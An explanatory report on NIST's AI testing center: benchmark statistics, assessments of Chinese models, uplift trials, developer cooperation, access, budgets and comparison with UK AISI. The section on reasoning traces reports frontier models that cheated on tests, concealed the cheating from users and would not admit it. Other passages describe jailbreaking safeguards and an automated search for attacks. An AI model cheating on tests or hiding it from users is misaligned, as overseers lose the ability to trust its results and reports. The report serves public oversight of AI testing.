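Suppose the center gives a model 200 hacking tasks and the model solves 120 of them, or 60 percent. If the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks testers could have set, a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary. For a proportion *p* on *n* tasks it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the result is 60 percent, plus or minus 7 percentage points.

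A rival model solves 132 tasks, or 66 percent. That lead is too small for the center to say which model is better at hacking. The rival's score has a standard error of about 3.3 points, and combining it with the first model's 3.5 gives a standard error for the difference of √(3.5² + 3.3²), or about 4.8 points. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in the first model's favor to about 15 points in the rival's. Two equally good models would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

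That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks. If both models attempted the same 200, the testers can compare them task by task, which statisticians call pairing. Easy tasks that both models solve and hard tasks that neither can solve do not help to separate them. Only the tasks on which the models differ do. Suppose the results looked like this:

| | Rival solved it | Rival failed |
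|---|---|---|
| First model solved it | 112 | 8 |
| First model failed | 20 | 60 |

The scores are still 60 and 66 percent, but the models differed on only 28 tasks, and the rival solved 20 of those. The standard error of the difference falls to about 2.6 points, so a gap of 6 points is now hard to attribute to chance. Pairing helps this much only because the two models tend to solve the same tasks. If they had differed on 92 tasks, with the rival solving 52 and the other model 40, the standard error would still be about 4.8 points, and pairing would not have reduced it.

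The other remedy is to use more tasks. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. Without pairing, an observed 6-point gap becomes distinguishable from chance at about 500 tasks. But if the rival's true advantage were 6 points, a test of that size would detect it only about half the time, and detecting it four times out of five would take about 1,000 tasks. Writing a good hacking task can take an expert days, so a benchmark like ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, is hard to enlarge.

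The right interval also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. NIST's guidance on statistical models, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, how well a model does on these particular questions, from *generalized accuracy*, how well it would do on the population of similar questions. The 7-point margin above is for generalized accuracy. The margin for benchmark accuracy is smaller because it leaves out the random variation that comes from the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when the evidence does not show that they differ on similar questions in general.

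The center and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory tested several methods on 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks. They favor a statistical model that estimates both each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It often gives narrower uncertainty intervals, though it requires more assumptions, and it can reveal faulty questions. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models.

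Statistics cannot fix an invalid test. If cheating adds 5 points to a model's score, running 10,000 tasks will give a very precise estimate of a number that is 5 points too high.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind

By November 2026 the center had published at least six assessments of Chinese models. The first covered several models from DeepSeek, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed in November 2025. The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model tested in April 2026, shows how the center turns many scores into one conclusion.

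According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the center used nine benchmarks in five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It compared the model with two leading American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a cheaper one, GPT-5.4 mini. These are some of the results:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
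|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Fixing public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Translating programs, private test (PortBench) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Overall score, with 95% interval | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

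The overall score comes from a method that psychologists developed for school exams. Each AI model gets one number for its ability, θ, and each task gets one for its difficulty, δ. A model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two numbers, and is one half when they are equal. The center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its scale, an extra 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times out of four, and GPT-5.5 more than nine times out of ten.

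DeepSeek V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so the center reported that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier. The scores in the table support a large gap between DeepSeek V4 and the two leading American models, even allowing for the margins of error. They don't clearly separate it from GPT-5.4 mini, because the difference is 51 points and its margin of error is about 54 if the two errors are independent.

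DeepSeek V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark but 34 points behind on the center's private programming test. Contamination could explain the difference, but so could the tasks, because the private test involves translating whole programs rather than fixing faults in them.

NIST contrasts its result with DeepSeek's own data, which it reads as putting the model level with American models that were about two months old. That contrast makes DeepSeek's claims look bolder than they were. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out that DeepSeek's technical paper conceded the model was three to six months behind. DeepSeek's estimate was therefore roughly three to six months, compared with NIST's eight.

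The eight-month figure also depends on how much weight each subject gets. The center weighted its five areas equally, which is a sensible default. DeepSeek V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test, so there was almost no lag in that subject. The lag in cybersecurity was large, but that result rests on a single benchmark, for which the center estimated DeepSeek V4's score from a subset of the tasks.

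The center took two precautions that other testers could copy. It chose its benchmarks before it had the results, so it could not pick the ones on which an American model won. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, to make sure that a bad set-up was not lowering the model's scores. The center also published a finding that favored the Chinese company. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where the center compared costs.

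NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the first DeepSeek assessment, mixed measurement with judgment. It listed "adoption" among the ways the models lagged behind American ones, but how many people use a model is a fact about the market and is weak evidence of how well the model works. An agency whose remit includes promoting American AI ought to be especially careful with such wording, because readers who distrust the headline may also distrust the numbers.

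Assessments like these can also measure capabilities for which developers have published no results. In the GLM-5.2 study, NIST noted that Z.ai had published no results on cyber benchmarks. The center's tests indicated that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

### Does the model make people more capable?

A benchmark measures what a model can do alone. For biological and chemical weapons, the more important question is often what a person can do with the model's help. A model that answers every question on a virology exam might still be of little use to a beginner who cannot keep cells alive in a dish, while a model with a lower score might explain a laboratory technique clearly enough for the beginner to succeed.

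An uplift study directly tests whether a model helps people complete a task. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give both the same task, and let only one group use the model. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a difference in their success is evidence of the model's effect. For dangerous subjects, researchers substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills. This substitution is the weak point in the study's validity, because someone has to judge how similar the skills are.

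The center's November draft, NIST SP 2400-801, covers how to run such studies, though researchers are still debating the basics. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the methodological challenges of using randomized trials in this way. One obvious difficulty is that the comparison group has to do without the model, but its members may have years of practice with other AI systems, and it isn't clear whether they should be allowed to use those. A trial of laboratory skills can also take months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. And volunteers who have never used a model for scientific work may get less out of it than a determined attacker would.

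Studies with human participants also give less precise results than benchmarks, because people are expensive and samples are therefore small. Suppose 100 beginners work with a model and 100 without, and 30 succeed in the first group against 20 in the second. The model seems to have raised the success rate by half. But the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from slightly below zero to about 22 points. The model might have made no difference, or it might have doubled the number of people who could do the task. Simple pairing, in which each person does the same task with and without the model, doesn't work either, because beginners learn from their first attempt.

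Even a voluntary common standard would help. If several laboratories ran small trials with the same task, comparison group rules and definition of success, a later researcher could combine their results into an estimate that none of them had the resources to produce alone.

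## Why companies cooperate with a standards agency

The center can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees. Supporters of the voluntary approach see this as a strength. They argue that a company will show more to testers who cannot fine it or delay its product. With this access, which no law entitles them to, the testers find faults they would otherwise have missed, and the company repairs them because it doesn't want to sell a faulty product.

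This argument could fail at any step. A company might share no more with NIST than it would with a regulator, share only what testers could have found out anyway, or hear the findings and change nothing. The longest record for checking the argument is that of the Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST began in 2013.

### How NIST wrote the Cybersecurity Framework

Private companies own most of America's critical infrastructure. Bills to protect it from hackers failed in the 2011–2012 Congress, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the White House issued an executive order because there was no legislation. *Executive Order 13636* (2013) gave NIST a year to lead the writing of a cybersecurity framework and required an open public review. NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1* explains that NIST got the job because it was a non-regulatory agency and an unbiased source of scientific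 data.

NIST began by asking companies which security standards they already used, and received more than 270 responses. It then held five workshops, one online and four at universities around the country. It published an outline in July 2013 and a full draft in August, and released version 1.0 on February 12, 2014, exactly a year after the order. By NIST's count, more than 3,000 people attended the workshops and the drafts drew 15,000 comments.

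One reason for companies to take part was that the framework could lead to binding requirements. The order gave no agency new regulatory power, but it told agencies that already regulated infrastructure security to study the preliminary framework. Those agencies had to report whether they had clear authority to base requirements on it and, if existing rules were too weak, propose further action. A power company that skipped the workshops risked having to meet requirements based on a framework its competitors had helped write.

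In December 2014 Congress put the program into NIST's founding statute and described it as voluntary, based on consensus and led by industry.

### What regulators may do with the information

The same law added a protection for companies. Under section 272(e) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, no federal, state, tribal or local agency may use information that NIST receives for this program "to regulate the activity of any entity."

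Suppose an electric company tells NIST, during work on the framework, that half of its substations still use the manufacturer's default password. A state utility commission cannot use that admission to impose a requirement on the company or on a rival utility, because the ban protects "any entity," not only the one that gave the information. But Congress did not change existing reporting duties. If the commission already requires utilities to report weak passwords, the company must still report them, and the commission can act on that report.

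The ban does not cover AI testing, so it does not protect a developer that shows the center a dangerous flaw in a model. Federal trade secret law offers some protection, but it mainly covers disclosure to outsiders, not what another agency may do with the information.

NIST cannot punish a developer, but other parts of the government can, which weakens the argument for cooperation. NIST's parent department administers export controls, which the administration used on two of Anthropic's models in 2026. A careful company lawyer would therefore want to know who else will read the center's results.

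### Who adopted the framework, and did it help?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has spent years asking whether companies use the framework. The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, and nine departments and agencies are responsible for them. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, published in February 2018, reported that none of the nine had measured use of the framework in their sectors, and that none of the 16 councils representing the sectors had a measure of it either.

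Progress was slow. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that two of the nine agencies had methods for determining adoption, two had begun to develop them, and five had none. GAO also interviewed 12 organizations, all of which used at least part of the framework and reported some benefit. In GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), the auditors counted by sector:

| | Sectors, out of 16 |
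|---|---|
| Agencies had determined adoption, at least among some organizations | 3 |
| Agencies had taken first steps | 4 |
| Agencies had taken no steps | 9 |
| Agencies could identify no improvement from the framework | 11 |

In two of the three sectors with an answer, the government had imposed some kind of security requirement. In one, the Defense Department found that about 95 percent of its contracts, excluding those for off-the-shelf products, required the contractor to follow related NIST guidance, though that doesn't prove that contractors complied. The other sector was the government itself, where a 2017 order had made the framework mandatory for federal agencies. Of 96 agencies assessed, 71 were at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework.

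The third sector was water, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered utilities voluntary assessments. By October 2021, it had found that 146 of the 264 eligible utilities had adopted the framework. According to GAO, these utilities carried out 38 percent of the framework's activities at first and 50 percent after two follow-up assessments. This is good evidence that they improved, but they may not be typical of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, because utilities that ask for help are probably more eager to improve than those that don't.

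Elsewhere, officials had little evidence of whether companies used the framework. People had downloaded it about 1.6 million times by October 2021, but a download doesn't show that anyone followed it. The Department of Agriculture sent questions to about 350 representatives of the food sector and got too few answers to be useful. After more attempts, it concluded in January 2025 that adoption was unknown, partly because companies were unwilling to share the information. GAO then closed its recommendation to the department as implemented on the basis of that finding.

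The Treasury Department told GAO it could not compel banks to answer questions about the framework. Its officials believed banks concentrate on what their regulators require. As of February 2026, Treasury still had not identified any steps it had taken to develop a way to measure improvement.

Some later figures are more encouraging. Hospitals that answered one survey had adopted 70.7 percent of the framework, and by June 2026 GAO had closed eight of the ten recommendations it made in 2020. But a later GAO report on ransomware again recommended that agencies find out which security practices their sectors had adopted.

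Large numbers of companies helped a non-regulatory agency write the framework, but many were much less willing to tell the government what they did with it. Nobody collected the evidence that would show whether the framework failed.

The water program also suggests that companies will sometimes open up to an agency that can punish them. EPA regulates drinking water, yet 146 utilities let it assess their security. They received technical help and an action plan in return, and a useful service may matter as much to a company as safety from punishment.

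The center is in a better position than these departments were because it can run a model and see what it does, while they had to ask companies about their practices. But it still depends on the developer to provide the model, and it cannot tell from a test before release whether the developer keeps a fix in place afterwards.

### The agreements with developers

In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they provided for access to major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. FedScoop noted that the agreements went further than the voluntary commitments 16 companies had already made to the Biden administration, because the government could now review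 the models themselves.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI on May 5, 2026. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

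The legal form of an agreement affects how far each side can rely on it. A *memorandum of understanding* records what two parties intend to do. Neither can usually sue if the other doesn't follow through, although the wording can create binding duties. A *cooperative research and development agreement* is a more formal arrangement between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but no money, and the two sides agree in advance who will own any inventions.

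A research agreement also gives a company stronger confidentiality protection. Federal law forbids the laboratory from disclosing the partner's trade secrets and allows it to withhold information produced by the joint research for up to five years. This would reassure a developer handing over an unreleased model, but it could also keep results from the public until long after the model is obsolete.

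Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson who said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). NIST used only the general word "agreements" for the three newer partnerships. It announced these agreements without publishing their texts, and details about them later disappeared from a government website.

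Outsiders don't know how early a developer has to provide a model, how long the testers may keep it, or whether the developer can object to publication. They also don't know which agencies may see the results or how a company can end its agreement. The public has seen reports on only a few of the evaluations.

### What the testing has changed

Cooperation has led companies to fix some security flaws. In September 2025, NIST reported that the center and UK AISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in the companies' systems. Both companies published accounts of the resulting improvements. OpenAI reported fixing two flaws within one business day in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web for its user.

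In this case, cooperation worked as its supporters say it should. The companies gave the testers access, the testers found flaws that the companies had missed, and the companies fixed them. The companies' own accounts are useful evidence of this, because a developer gains little by crediting outsiders with finding its mistakes.

It was also a fairly easy case, because a flaw that lets an attacker harm a company's customers is bad for business, and the company would want to fix it whoever found it. The repairs do not show what a developer would do about a problem it could solve only by delaying a major release or removing a feature that customers pay for. Because UK AISI took part, the repairs are also better evidence that companies cooperate with testers who lack the power to punish them than that they cooperate with a standards agency in particular.

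### Capture and quiet withdrawal

Critics worry that cooperation will lead to capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to examine. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) raises this concern about an OpenAI plan for the center to develop measurements with the companies it measures. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark for a dangerous ability also defines what counts as dangerous.

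The center would also need to hire people who have worked at the leading developers, because few others have the skills. Some of them may hope to return. Khan accepts that industry has to contribute, but wants the center to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and make the final decision on their content. Khan also recommends conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods before staff move between the center and the developers.

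In a small example of industry's influence, NIST says that industry participants at the second Cybersecurity Framework workshop helped it understand "which topics should be avoided in the Framework." They may have steered NIST away from topics that didn't belong there, or from ones that would have been inconvenient for them.

The center has announced testing agreements with five developers. If OpenAI or Anthropic left, it would lose early access to some of the most capable models, and its staff know this when they decide what to publish. NIST's defenders can point to its face recognition tests, in which it published poor results under the developers' names, but 99 developers took part in the 2019 study, and NIST could have lost any one of them without much damage.

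Capture would also do less harm at the center than at a licensing agency. A captured licensing agency can keep new competitors out of the market, but the center has no power to do so. The greater risk is that a captured center would publish an unduly reassuring report on a model, and that customers would believe it because it came from NIST.

A voluntary program may also miss the companies that most need testing. Amazon, for instance, kept its Rekognition software out of the face recognition tests. This has been less of a problem among frontier developers so far, because several leading American companies have signed agreements. A company that takes part can still choose which models to submit. The 2024 agreements referred to "major new models," which leaves room for argument about whether they cover a minor update.

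A company can also stop cooperating. Doing so openly would be embarrassing, since customers and members of Congress would ask what it had to hide. But it could quietly cooperate less by giving the testers two days with a model instead of two weeks, or by no longer removing the safeguards before testing. It would still officially be a partner, and because the terms are secret, nobody outside would notice. NIST could make this harder by reporting how long the testers had the model and which version they received for each test.

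### Cooperation under the threat of regulation

Companies may be cooperating with NIST because they fear the alternative is worse. The timing fits this explanation. Companies helped write the Cybersecurity Framework in 2013 while regulators were studying it as a possible basis for requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force. The agreements of May 2026 came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering closer oversight, including government clearance of new models before release, according to Axios.

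But timing is weak evidence, because agreements like these take time to negotiate. The events of 2025 are better evidence. That January, President Trump revoked Biden's order and promised a lighter approach, which should have reduced the pressure from Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the center anyway, and in September NIST announced the repairs. State legislatures were still considering AI laws, so the threat never disappeared completely, but the companies evidently didn't need an immediate federal threat to cooperate.

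If companies cooperate partly because they fear regulation, the standards agency can still do its job as long as another body can credibly threaten to regulate. Companies might then prefer to deal with NIST because it cannot regulate them itself. The voluntary approach would weaken if Congress, the states and other agencies all ruled out regulation.

### Why OpenAI wants a stronger center

In June 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to make part of the arrangement compulsory. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed establishing the center permanently in law, with more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once the center had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release.

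The center would recommend changes but could not block a release. Developers would publish its findings and explain how they responded. They would face penalties if they broke the rules on transparency, reporting and safety. If the center missed a legal deadline for finishing its evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI argued that no single company should decide how fast AI advances. It also wrote that policymakers can see little of how far AI is speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and pointed out that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate. The White House had just put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating potential risks, but OpenAI wanted a civilian agency to do it, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported.

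The plan also suits OpenAI as a business. OpenAI already lets the center test its models, and a compulsory evaluation would put its leading competitors through the same process. The plan would also override state laws covering the same risks, so OpenAI would have one set of federal rules to follow. These advantages help explain why a company would ask for more oversight of itself, though they don't make the proposal wrong.

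Khan objects that a "mandatory" evaluation with no power to stop a release is closer to advice. Under the deadline rule, the requirement would also be weakest when the center was busiest. Khan suggests giving the center a limited extension in such cases, or funding it well enough to keep up. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year in funding; the center had roughly $15 million for 2026. Khan also warns that Congress might cancel the state laws years before the center had developed the tests meant to replace them.

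OpenAI's plan would end a developer's right to refuse a test but still leave the center unable to punish anyone for the result. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, according to Khan, Anthropic called for a system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic was one of the first two companies to sign a voluntary agreement, so its proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers will work only with a tester that cannot punish them. But supporting such a law in public is easier than being open with an inspector who can stop the next release, which no American frontier developer has yet had to do under such a law.

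## How deeply government testers can examine a model

A developer that agrees to testing still decides how much of the model to show. It can offer the government the same chat window that customers use, or hand over the model itself and the records of its training. It can also allow two days for testing or two months. Access, time and expertise vary separately, so testers may have extensive access to a model but too little time to use it, or they may have enough time but lack anyone who knows enough about nerve agents to judge the answers.

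### From the chat window to the training records

The shallowest kind of access is the *public interface*, where a tester sees only what the safeguards let through. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Its system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. A tester with only Fable 5 would learn about the safeguards, but little about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

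Ordinary customers must also accept terms of service, which can forbid attempts to break the safeguards. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in March that the center's memoranda with developers waive those terms, so its testers can try jailbreaks and probe for security flaws.

Reduced safeguards let testers see what a model can do, but not always how it did it. For that they need the *reasoning trace*, the text that a model writes for itself while it works. Testers can't rely on asking the model instead. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models UK AISI caught cheating would not admit it. Forkast reports that UK AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 often left its cheating out of summaries for the user while calling it cheating in its reasoning. Testers who saw only the answers could have recorded some of those attempts as honest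 successes.

Testers who have a model's *weights*, its trained parameters, can train it further to find out how easily a thief could remove its safeguards. The center can download the weights of Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, so in this respect it can examine them more deeply than it can examine leading American models, whose developers don't share the weights.

*Training records* show what data a developer trained a model on and what happened during training. Testers with access to them can answer questions that testing alone cannot. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro came much closer to GPT-5.5 on a public programming benchmark than on a private one, and the center could not tell whether this was because the public questions were in its training data. A search of that data might have settled the question.

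NIST has documented only part of the center's own access. When it announced the agreements of May 2026, NIST confirmed that developers often reduced or removed safeguards for the center, but it did not mention the reasoning traces, weights or training records of American models then or in March. The center may receive some of these under unpublished agreements. The count of more than 40 evaluations by that May is good evidence that the center was active, but it reveals little about how deeply the center examined the models, because NIST did not say how many evaluations took place before release or how long any of them lasted.

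### How long the testers have

A short test can make a capable model look weak, because a model stopped early has less chance to reach the later steps of a task. UK AISI also ran the simulated network attack from the Kimi K3 assessment on GPT-5.5. A chart that The Decoder reproduced plots the steps completed against the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model could process. The testers limited Kimi K3 to 100 million tokens per attempt.

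Testers also need time to find the best way of using a model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that results increasingly depend on the software around a model, so testers have to experiment with different setups. They then have to read hundreds of pages of reasoning to learn whether the model understood a problem or just tried every possibility, and whether a bad question caused a failure.

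Too little time for testing safeguards makes a model look safer than it is. According to MLex, UK AISI reported that it had tested more than 30 frontier models and could still jailbreak all of them, but that doing so took 40 times as long as it once had. A team that stopped after the time that used to be enough would now report that the safeguards had held.

The center has automated part of this work. It told NIST's advisory committee that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt. Its system searches for attacks with an evolutionary method, building new attempts from the more successful ones, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. This measure is more informative than a pass or fail against a fixed list of attacks, because real attackers can keep trying.

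NIST has published dates that show how long the center spent testing GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which were already available to the public, but it has published no comparable dates for unreleased American models.

### Before release, after release and after a fix

Testers who first see a model after its release can still find flaws, but by then customers are using it. They also miss the period when the developer is still building safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explains that testers previously worked with early versions of Anthropic's safeguards, and that Anthropic changed them because of what the testers found. UK AISI had no such opportunity with Claude Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not give it the model before release.

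In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and affected Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, which the companies had launched on September 22. The administration then changed its mind (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days.

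American testers continued to get access first. The center can be as well placed as any outside tester to examine models that a developer intends to sell.

A developer may also fix a flaw badly, or fix only the example that testers reported, so the right to retest is valuable. Penligent, a security company, reports that UK AISI found broadly effective jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, even though OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that testers reported. If testing had ended after one round, OpenAI could have truthfully said it had fixed every reported attack while the model remained open to similar ones.

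The center shares its results with developers in confidence so that they can improve their safeguards. NIST has not announced any right to test the improved version before release. The center can check the fix once the model is public, but if the fix failed, the developer has already released a flawed model.

### Borrowing people who know about weapons

Testing whether a model can help build a nuclear or chemical weapon requires knowing the right answers, many of which governments keep secret. A tester who doesn't know them may mistake a confident but wrong answer for a dangerous one, or overlook the one correct detail in an answer that seems vague.

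NIST has no weapons laboratories, so in November 2024 it announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the center chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the Energy Department and ten national laboratories joined, as did parts of the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA). The National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security also joined. Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian networks.

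By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. They lend experts, equipment and other resources, write tests together and carry out joint risk assessments. They also do red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

The Energy Department is especially useful because it includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. A memorandum of understanding between the two departments also covers that agency and notes the Energy Department's ability to test for national security threats from AI (Department of Energy, 2024). The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories, announced its own membership in December 2024, and the other members include Commerce, Defense and other departments (PNNL, 2024).

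NIST has not described a joint test in detail, but the center and a weapons laboratory could divide the work. The center has the relationship with the developer and knows how to get the best performance out of a model. The laboratory could write the questions, put them to the model in its own secure rooms and grade the answers. It could then tell the center only how much help the model had given, so the center's staff would never need to see the questions.

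Such a test would fit the center's remit. The task list on NIST's page limits the center to unclassified work only in evaluations it leads, and the center's agreements with developers allow for classified settings. The center can therefore take part in a classified test if another agency leads it. The remit affects who runs the test and who controls the result more than whether the government can do it.

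Agencies that lend experts to the center have their own priorities and may need those experts back. Executive Order 14409, for example, gave the Secretary of the Treasury and the directors of the NSA and CISA the job of developing a classified test of cyber capabilities. Senator Ted Budd noted this in a letter asking two White House officials to let the center continue its work (Budd, 2026). The NSA and CISA were both founding members of TRAINS.

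Belonging to the taskforce does not guarantee an agency access to a model. According to IFP, CISA still could not use Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release in the spring of 2026, although protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks is CISA's main job. One of the taskforce's goals is also to pass findings to national security agencies for use in their own missions, which may make developers more careful about what they show the center.

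### What the center can afford

Reports of the center's budget differ because they count different things.

| Annual amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Money that Congress appropriated for fiscal year 2026 |
| $15 million | The same appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan spread over 2025 and 2026 |
| $20 million | The amount in the AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, as of July 2026 |
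| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited center |
| $27 million | The President's request for 2027, made up of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a center that could do all its assigned tasks |

The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and fiscal 2026 ended on September 30. Unless Congress grants more, the $10 million ABC News reported in November is therefore a better guide to what the center can count on. Transformer reported that the House bill is limited to $20 million because the Appropriations Committee set a ceiling.

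IFP built its $84 million estimate from the tasks that the AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary had given the center. It asked people at evaluation organizations how many staff each task would take, and compared their answers with staffing at similar bodies. It budgeted about $350,000 a year per person, including benefits and other costs. The main items are $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and tracking AI progress, $10.2 million for sharing results and working with industry and foreign governments, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government.

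Those four items come to $52 million, enough for about 150 people. The other $32 million pays for managers and support staff, a 10 percent allowance for overhead, outside contractors and computing. IFP sets computing at 8 percent of the cost of staff and overhead, or roughly $6 million.

This cost estimate may be too low. IFP assumes that most tests will last for many years before they need major updates, but some tests in the GLM-5.2 study were already too easy to show which model was better. If difficult tests become too easy that quickly, the center will have to keep paying people to write new ones. Longer attempts by more capable models could also make computing a larger share of the cost.

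The $26 million version would still include the core tests for cyber and weapons risks, propaganda and backdoors, but the tests would be less frequent and cover less. It would also still include writing basic standards. Most of the cuts fall outside model testing. It would drop joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and events to attract outside programmers. It could not incorporate AI incidents into industry standards or do much to protect developers' secrets from theft. It would have little capacity to advise intelligence agencies on what to find out about foreign AI, or to help set up a proposed network through which banks and utilities would warn one another of AI-enabled attacks.

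NIST could find some of the money itself. IFP estimates that about 70 percent of NIST's $1.1 billion research account is flexible. But the agency's internal scientific funding is shrinking, according to the minutes of its March 2026 advisory committee meeting (NIST, 2026), so more money for the center would probably mean less for other laboratories.

A larger budget would pay for more testers, longer attacks, more computing power and better secure facilities. The center would still have no right to a developer's weights or training records, and it still could not lead a classified evaluation under its present mandate.

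### The flaws that UK AISI found

UK AISI shows what a tester can do with more money but no more legal power than the center. Transformer reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times the center's staff and almost six times its funding, using a figure of $15 million for the center. The Associated Press later put the center's budget at $10 million, one-eighth of UK AISI's. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

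Transformer also noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered, and none that the center had.

The system cards can't establish that the center found nothing, because developers decide what to include in them and the center gives developers its results in confidence. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 had separate sections on cyber evaluations by the center and by UK AISI, so the center was testing OpenAI's models that spring.

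The center's own publications don't settle the matter either. Every assessment of a particular model on NIST's 2026 list covers a Chinese model, even though the center had testing agreements with five American developers. In June the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing its findings, and Budd asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible." The public was unlikely to see any findings on GPT-5.6 or Mythos 5.

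The two bodies also often work together, which makes it hard to say which of them found what. They jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and Kimi K3 in 2026, and both helped find the security flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed in 2025.

UK AISI probably finds more flaws than NIST. It has more staff to look for them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-deployment evaluations with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. NIST has published no comparable total. Legal powers cannot explain the difference, since neither body can force a developer to hand over a model. The remaining explanations are money, staff, the choice of what to test and the willingness to let developers publish the results, but the available evidence does not show how much each contributes.

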